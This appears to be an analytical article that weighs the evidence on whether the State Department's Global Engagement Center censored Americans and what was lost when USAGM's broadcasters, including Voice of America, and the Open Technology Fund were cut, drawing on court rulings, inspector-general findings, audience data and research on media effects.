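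The project handled 639 tickets that fell within its scope. The GEC submitted 15 tips, 13 of which named a foreign state outlet or proxy, such as the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik or Spanish-language accounts that supported Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. The analysts ignored six tips and raised the content of the other nine with technology companies. DiResta found no request for censorship in any of them. The chart Jordan cited shows the GEC on 2.5 per cent of tickets, though he had described it as one of the organisations that appeared most often in the system.

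Across the whole project, the platforms took no detectable action on 65 per cent of the links that analysts reported. They labelled 21 per cent, removed 13 per cent and put a warning screen or similar obstacle in front of the remaining 1 per cent. Many of the removals involved phishing or fake official accounts. These percentages cover reports prompted by tips from any source, so they can't show how platforms treated the reports that came from the GEC's tips. DiResta separately checked the 192 links in the GEC tickets and found much of the material still online without a label. Five of the Twitter accounts no longer seem to exist, including one that belonged to Fort Russ News, an outlet with ties to the Kremlin.

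Critics have focused most on one ticket, EIP-556. Shortly before election day, somebody leaked recordings of Zoom calls run by the Sunrise Movement, an American climate group, and involving left-wing activists and federal employees. Edited clips went viral, and right-wing media reported that the participants were planning a "coup" and meant to shut down Washington. A GEC analyst sent tweets about the videos to the EIP, explaining that the tweets had turned up in a search for foreign amplification of stories about election violence. The analyst added that possible links to "U.S. persons" ruled out further investigation, and that such content was "ripe for foreign proxy media amplification". Three days later, the same analyst reported that Sputnik was spreading the claims.

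Critics can fairly say that this looks like a way around the rules, because an official who is not allowed to investigate Americans passed their posts to a private group that is. DiResta can fairly answer that the analyst disclosed this limit, stayed within it, and was right about the Russians. In the ticket, the analyst did not ask anyone to take the tweets down, but did send domestic political speech to a project that was in regular contact with the platforms.

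Applebaum's sentence is therefore wrong as she wrote it. The GEC played a small role in an American project about an American election, and at least once it passed on material that did not come from a foreign source. The record supports a narrower claim, that nearly all of its tips concerned foreign propaganda and nobody has shown that they led a platform to silence an American. All this happened under Trump, which undercuts those who blame Joe Biden, and Trump's own State Department lawyers approved the GEC's participation, according to DiResta.

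The EIP record has no bearing on Rubio's claim that lists of accounts went straight to the companies. That charge is potentially more serious because it involves officials dealing directly with platforms, but Rubio's article gives too little detail to show how many of the users were American or what the companies did.

### What the courts decided

The best-known case, Missouri v. Biden, concerned pressure on social media companies from across the federal government. In July 2023 Terry Doughty, a district judge in Louisiana, restricted contact between much of the government and the platforms. The appeals court narrowed his order and removed the State Department from it, finding "no indication" that GEC officials had flagged specific content for censorship. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out what remained by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not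 shown the kind of injury that would let them seek such an order. The justices did not decide whether anyone had unlawfully pressured the platforms. The parties settled in March 2026, and the settlement binds three health and cybersecurity bodies but not the State Department.

A second lawsuit targeted the researchers. America First Legal, a group founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued DiResta, Stanford and others on behalf of Jill Hines, an anti-vaccine activist, and Jim Hoft, who runs the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit. Doughty, who had earlier accepted much of the censorship theory, also heard this case. He allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents, then dismissed the case on 1 July 2026.

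In *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026), DiResta quotes him as agreeing that the evidence had confirmed "the absence of any factual basis" for concluding that the projects coerced platforms to censor the plaintiffs. Hines's content appeared in a single ticket, which an analyst had marked as out of scope. The Gateway Pundit appeared in 19 tickets, some of which the researchers sent to platforms. In at least one case, Facebook had labelled the post hours earlier.

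None of these rulings fully clears the GEC. The Supreme Court decided its case on standing, and Hines and Hoft were suing private researchers. Still, critics had subpoenas, discovery and at least one sympathetic judge, and they did not document a case in which the GEC got an American's lawful post removed.

### The search for proof

The administration then had sole access to the files. In the spring of 2025 Beattie requested records of everything the GEC had exchanged with a long list of people and organisations, including Applebaum, Bill Gates, Bill Kristol, a German minister, DiResta and anyone connected with the EIP. Applebaum, who heard about the request from a reporter at MIT Technology Review, says being on the list made her nervous. According to *The X -"Nothing Burger" - Files* (Blum, 2026), the search also worried members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

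The results came out on 21 August 2026. Sarah Rogers, Beattie's successor and now Trump's nominee to run USAGM, had tried to pass documents to Jennica Pounds, who posts about the "deep state" on X as DataRepublican. Pounds refused to publish them and made the approach public. Rogers then posted them herself in a 19-part thread, calling the EIP a "censorship-by-proxy operation". Pounds, who turned out to be working part-time for the Pentagon, called the documents "nothingburgers".

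The thread relied heavily on EIP-556. Rogers wrote that the project had tracked 475,581 tweets about the Zoom calls. Researchers arrived at that figure after the election, when they measured how far rumours had spread. The GEC had not sent those tweets to anyone, and Twitter had not deleted them on the project's advice. An earlier claim that researchers had got 22 million tweets suppressed was based on a misreading of the same kind of count. The activist Mike Benz did the most to spread it.

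Applebaum responded in September with another Atlantic essay, writing that after a year and a half neither Beattie nor anyone else had "managed to prove that the plot ever existed". The release supports her on this. Rogers chose what to publish and presumably led with her most damaging material, yet the release contained no order or request to delete a post. Rogers also quoted testimony from Daniel Kimmage, a former GEC deputy, that the centre dealt with foreign disinformation and not American media. Rogers called this a lie but, according to Applebaum, offered no proof.

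By then Applebaum was saying that a GEC official had exchanged about a dozen emails with the Stanford project, almost all about Russian accounts. That is more accurate than her statement a year earlier that the centre had no role in the United States, though the extracts in her newsletter don't mention the change.

She also argued that the theory itself had done damage. Stanford closed its observatory after the lawsuits and subpoenas, and other universities cut back similar work. The administration has imposed visa bans on Europeans who campaigned for online regulation, including GDI's director, Clare Melford. A judge has blocked the bans for now as "likely viewpoint discriminatory", according to an investigation by Type Investigations with MIT Technology Review.

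### Whether the office worked

Beattie told Applebaum that the GEC was both a censor and "woefully and embarrassingly ineffective on its own terms". Both accusations can be true, since an office could fail to counter Moscow and still censor Americans. But Beattie gave no measure of the GEC's failure. According to Crozier's *Trump Admin Shuts Down Agency That Drove Online 'Censorship'* (2025), Rubio said the office cost more than $50 million a year, but that figure doesn't measure what the office achieved.

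Applebaum hasn't shown that the centre succeeded either. She describes campaigns that it exposed and agreements that it signed, but she doesn't describe platforms removing accounts as a result or audiences ceasing to believe a story. One of the centre's projects was Cat Park, a 2022 online game that taught players aged 15 and over how propagandists manipulate people. Critics called it subliminal training to dismiss allegations of corruption. About 100,000 people had played it by 2024, far fewer than had played similar games from the same Dutch designers.

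James Rubin, who used to run the GEC, calls the closure "unilateral disarmament", the phrase Applebaum used. Type Investigations reports that Iran has since used artificial intelligence to produce war propaganda and that Russia is trying to get its material into the data that American companies use to train chatbots. In the summer of 2025, someone using AI to impersonate Rubio contacted lawmakers and diplomats, a few months after the department dismissed the staff who worked on such fakes. These are good reasons to want somebody to counter disinformation, though they don't prove that the GEC did it well.

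The State Department seems to have reached a similar view. On 26 August 2026 one of its contractors advertised for a research analyst to support the department's public diplomacy office by studying foreign propaganda, investigating coordinated campaigns and mapping networks of bots. This is only one job, whereas the GEC had 125 employees, but it is hard to reconcile with Rubio's position that nobody in government should do this work. The analyst would also work with academia and civil society, the kind of partnership that Rogers had attacked five days earlier.

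## What was lost when the broadcasters were cut?

Officials accused the broadcasters of wasting public money, slanting the news to the left and hiring foreigners without proper checks, but not of censoring Americans. In March 2025 the White House announced that taxpayers were "no longer on the hook for radical propaganda" (Hong 2026, *Taxpayers are still paying $1.6 million a week*). A month earlier Elon Musk, then leading the administration's drive to cut spending, had written on X that nobody listened to the stations any more. If Musk was right, the United States lost very little by closing them, whatever Russia and China do.

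### Lake's charges

On 20 June 2025, the day of the 639 layoff notices, Lake described USAGM as "riddled with dysfunction, bias, and waste", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). Five days later, she told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that she had taken the job to reform the agency but decided within days that reform was nearly impossible, according to Rev's transcript, *Voice of America House Hearing*.

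Lake's security charge has a factual basis. She said that USAGM checked its recruits so poorly that other agencies took away its power to run background investigations. The Office of Personnel Management did revoke that power in August 2020, according to press coverage that Empower Oversight (2021), an advocacy group, cited in a letter to the State Department's inspector general. Lake's figures are harder to rely on. In the transcript, she says that 500 of 150 recruits had gone missing, which is impossible; she may have meant 500 of 1,500. She also said that the grantees had once nearly hired more than 20 spies, but offered the details only in a secure setting. Bad vetting is a good reason to vet people again, as Michael Pack's team did in 2020, but it doesn't explain why USAGM suspended nearly everybody.

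As evidence of bias, Lake said that VOA had refused to call Hamas terrorists, glamorised Che Guevara, aired videos that resembled campaign advertisements for Joe Biden and shown Trump with a swastika over his face. These few examples from a service in 49 languages can't show how common the problem was, and VOA's managers weren't well placed to know either. The State Department's Office of Inspector General found in 2020 that most of the networks' content went through at least two levels of editorial oversight, but VOA carried out programme reviews for only about half of its language services.

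Lake blamed the editorial firewall, the rule that keeps political appointees from directing coverage. Under her management, the slant seems to have shifted in Trump's favour. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) cites an NPR report that the executive in charge of the Persian service urged editors not to book guests who might criticise Trump. Lake had praised Trump on the service as "the president of peace". She defended the coverage to NPR, saying Trump's words were an essential part of any report on the Iranian struggle. Four VOA journalists have sued over alleged interference of this kind, and the court has not yet ruled.

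Lake listed as waste an $825,000 music show in New York, $400,000 in payments to African affiliates, $100,000 to sponsor an Afghan cricket team, $75,000 for a study of Mac computers and social distancing, and $6 million for consultants whose advice nobody implemented. These total $7.4 million, less than 1 per cent of USAGM's budget for a single year. Salon (2025) reported that she also cancelled a $250 million lease on a Pennsylvania Avenue building that the agency said lacked proper studio space. That was a much larger sum, but USAGM could have given up the building without cutting the broadcasts.

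Auditors give her some support. Nepyork's *Audit Finds Weaknesses in U.S. Agency for Global Media’s Oversight* reports that the external auditor of the 2024 accounts found several weaknesses, including in how USAGM supervised its grants. Even so, the agency had received 20 clean audit opinions in a row, according to Media Confidential's *Voice of America, Parent Agency Rebuffed Auditors* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. A clean opinion means the accounts are reliable, but the agency could still have spent the money badly. For 2025, the year of the cuts, USAGM withheld so much information that the auditor could not give an opinion.

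Some people who agreed with part of this criticism still wanted to keep the stations. Jeffrey Gedmin, a former president of RFE/RL, and James Glassman, who oversaw the broadcasters under George W. Bush, argued in July 2025 that the stations should be reformed rather than closed. Gedmin had an interest in the outcome because he ran the Middle East Broadcasting Networks, a USAGM grantee whose Arabic television channel, Alhurra, had stopped broadcasting that April.

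Michael McCaul, a senior Republican on the House committee, took a similar line with Lake in person. He commended her for tackling security lapses and weak editorial oversight, then told her that "we need America's voice in Iran right now". He also said that VOA and the OTF had helped him translate his report on the origins of COVID-19 and get it past China's firewall, and that the Chinese foreign minister had spoken out against the report. The reformers' position fits Lake's evidence better than her own does, because new managers could have corrected nearly everything on her list with the stations still on the air.

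### What the audience figures measure

USAGM's *Audience and Impact Overview for 2025* (2025) gives a budget of $866.9 million for fiscal 2024 and a weekly audience of 427 million, or about $2.03 a person for the year. The Biden administration's request of about $950 million for 2025 would have raised that to roughly $2.20. VOA alone cost 73 cents a person, based on the $260 million budget and weekly audience of 354 million reported by USAGM (2024).

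The agency calculates its total by surveying people aged 15 and over, country by country. It counts each person once if they use at least one of its networks in a week, on any platform. Someone who catches a short VOA item on an Indonesian news channel therefore counts as much as someone who listens to Radio Farda every evening. The surveys date from fiscal 2020 to 2024, so some were four years old when USAGM added them up. Some figures also changed greatly between surveys. Uzbekistan's audience rose by 614 per cent, which could reflect real growth but makes it risky to rely on any single country's figure.

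The total is also a poor guide to the audience in closed societies. Indonesia, Nigeria, Mexico and India supply 168 million of the 427 million, and people there have many other sources of news. Iran and Russia together supply 22 million, about 5 per cent, but USAGM leaves out China, North Korea, Tibet and Xinjiang because it cannot run proper surveys there. The $2 average therefore combines a very cheap service for people with plenty of choice and a more expensive one, of unknown size, for people with almost none. Applebaum's case depends far more on the second group, and reaching them may well be worth more than $2 each.

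Even so, these numbers contradict Musk's claim that nobody was listening. In Iran alone, 12.2 million people used a US-funded network every week, and USAGM would have to be overstating its worldwide audience by a factor of hundreds for him to be even roughly right. Lake also gave some evidence against him. Reading from an article, she told the committee that Chinese embassy officials had met the leaders of VOA's Mandarin service every year to give their views on its content. If that is true, Beijing thought enough people were listening to make the meetings worthwhile.

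Besides reach, USAGM has tried to measure whether its work changes audiences, local media or governments, and *The Impact Model in Brief* (2024) describes more than 35 indicators for this. In the 2024 results, 76 per cent of VOA's weekly audience said its broadcasts had helped them form opinions on important issues, and 86 per cent considered its information trustworthy. But these people had chosen to tune in, and many presumably trusted VOA already. The survey cannot show what they would have believed without VOA.

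### A shutdown in one day

None of these figures influenced the cuts. In September 2026 the State Department's inspector general found that USAGM "could not demonstrate that it sufficiently considered the likely costs and benefits" of its changes, as Save VOA quotes the report. The inspector general called the one-day timetable for most of the changes "unprecedented" in the federal government. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Agency Kept Two Persian Speakers Until a War Started* (2026), a wry article with page references to the report, USAGM decided which languages to keep based on its reading of what the law required, not on its audience data.

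Lake had more or less conceded this in June 2025. When Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, asked for a record of any analysis behind the cuts, she answered, "We reviewed the statute", and suggested that he could look at emails. Her defence would be that Trump had ordered the agency cut to its legal minimum, so she did not need to weigh costs and benefits. If so, programmes were not kept or cut according to whether they were wasteful.

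The Persian service suffered most visibly from the haste. A memo on the legal minimum allotted it two posts, and USAGM told the White House budget office that VOA would keep broadcasting to Iran. Instead, the whole staff went on leave on 15 March and the service stopped. USAGM recalled them when the war with Iran began on 13 June. A week later, according to agency officials, it laid off all but two, one of whom did not know Persian and could not broadcast. Lake told the committee that lawsuits had frozen the agency and kept it from putting out news. The lawsuits can't explain why the service stopped, because it stopped on the first day of the cuts, before the VOA journalists had sued. By July 2026 the service had 66 employees, so the agency had evidently decided that the job needed more people.

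The savings have been slow to appear. The Washington Times (2025) reported Lake's statement that the August 2025 layoffs would "save the American people more of their hard-earned money". Hong estimates that paying the 420 employees still on leave in July 2026 costs $82.8 million a year, about two-fifths of the $200 million Congress gave VOA for 2026. Officials can fairly blame the courts for blocking the layoffs, but they could have put these people back to work, and they went to the appeals court to avoid doing so. The inspector general also found that USAGM could not properly document 99 per cent of its disposals of equipment and other property.

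Congress gave USAGM $652.7 million for 2026, $214 million less than the year before but far more than the $153 million the administration had requested for an "orderly shutdown". Taxpayers are paying three-quarters of the old budget for an agency that, in the inspector general's judgement, is less able to carry out its core mission. USAGM has agreed to six changes in response to the review, according to *USAGM Agrees To Six Changes After Inspector General Review* (Coats, 2026).

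### Who took the empty slots

Applebaum relies on a Wall Street Journal investigation for evidence that rivals fill the gap. Thailand's state broadcaster gave a regular VOA slot to a Chinese outlet, and an Indonesian news channel with a weekly programme for the Chinese diaspora replaced VOA's Mandarin reports with Chinese state television. The Journal also found that China was rushing to expand its media services in Africa, particularly in Ethiopia and Nigeria. A former USAGM employee told Applebaum that American broadcasters had been about to expand in Ethiopia themselves.

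The two Asian cases show that her prediction can come true quickly, but not how often it has. USAGM had 4,886 affiliates around the world, and a weekly programme in Mandarin can account for only a small fraction of USAGM's 65 million viewers and listeners in Indonesia. Other stations that lost their VOA material might have replaced it with programmes from Beijing or the BBC, or made their own. The African evidence is even harder to attribute to the cuts, because Chinese companies such as StarTimes were expanding there long before 2025.

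A slot also does not guarantee viewers. Applebaum conceded in 2024 that many Chinese-owned channels had few viewers. The 427 million figure cannot show whether that has changed, because all the surveys behind it predate the cuts. To test her claim properly, researchers would need to follow the same stations before and after March 2025, recording what they carried in place of VOA and how many viewers kept watching.

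The German Marshall Fund's *Washington Silences Its Own Voice* argues instead that no other international outlet or group of outlets could replicate what USAGM's networks did, especially in countries where audiences need special tools to access them. This seems to be the more serious loss, and it remains one even if China gains no viewers. Applebaum reports that RFE/RL has reduced or suspended programmes that count Russia's war dead, expose covert influence campaigns or serve minority-language audiences in Tatarstan, Bashkiria and the North Caucasus. A Tatar speaker may have no other source of independent news in that language. Some of the lost output has returned. RFA said in February 2026 that it had resumed its Mandarin, Tibetan and Uyghur services, with Mandarin at first only online.

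### Whether broadcasts change minds

The best support for Applebaum's fear of Chinese television comes from an experiment. In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the "China Model" Is Superior* (2024), Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues showed messages from the Chinese and American governments' foreign media to more than 6,000 people in 19 countries. The Chinese messages made viewers more favourable to China's political and economic system, and the American messages were less persuasive. So Chinese state media can persuade people who watch it, but the experiment doesn't show how many would choose to watch it outside a study.

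A study of the Cold War offers more support to sceptics of foreign broadcasting. Most East Germans could receive West German television, but people around Dresden lived too far from the transmitters. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Kern and Hainmueller used this difference and formerly secret opinion surveys to estimate the broadcasts' effect. People with access to Western television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of the regime, apparently because they watched it mainly for entertainment.

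RFE/RL offers far less entertainment than West German television did, so the West German result doesn't directly apply to Radio Liberty's reports on Siberian roads. But it does undermine the assumption that free media must weaken a dictatorship wherever people can receive them. Applebaum may be right that better-informed Russians or Iranians would restrain their rulers, but her claim needs evidence about the effects of news in particular.

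Applebaum gives more space to the celebrations in Moscow and Beijing. Simonyan, the head of RT, called the news a holiday on a talk show and, according to the German Marshall Fund, also described the shutdown as "awesome". The show's host gloated that dismissed Russian journalists would now have to compete for work as cleaners, and told independent journalists to die in a ditch. The hatred looks genuine, but boasting on television takes little effort. Blocking a station takes money and effort, so it is better evidence that a government fears the audience, though it doesn't show that the audience believes what it hears.

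### The Open Technology Fund

Two of Applebaum's figures concern the OTF, and they measure different things. Most of the 2 billion people a day who use privacy tools it has supported are probably sending ordinary messages rather than evading censorship. The fund helped pay for early work on the encryption that Signal and later WhatsApp adopted, and WhatsApp alone has more than 2 billion users. In fiscal 2024, USAGM counted 46 million people a month using its proxy tools, which get round blocks on websites. That figure is a much better guide to what censored countries stood to lose.

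Applebaum also warned in September 2025 that the OTF would have to cut off tens of millions of users in China, Russia, Cuba and Iran in November if the money for its virtual private networks was not renewed. The scale is plausible, given the 46 million, but her warning was a conditional forecast, not a report of what happened. Trump signed USAGM's 2026 appropriation on 3 February, about three months after her deadline, and it is unclear from the date alone whether the fund kept its users connected in the meantime.

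How much such a loss would matter depends on how people use the tools. Chen and Yang's *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half of those students never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Another group received both free access and small rewards for answering quizzes about stories on those sites. These students kept reading after the rewards ended, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed substantially.

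The experiment suggests that a tool for getting around censorship helps people a great deal, but only if they have a reason to look for foreign news. USAGM's broadcasters gave people one such reason. In fiscal 2024 their websites received 17.7 million visits a week through proxy tools, but most of VOA's language services have since stopped publishing.
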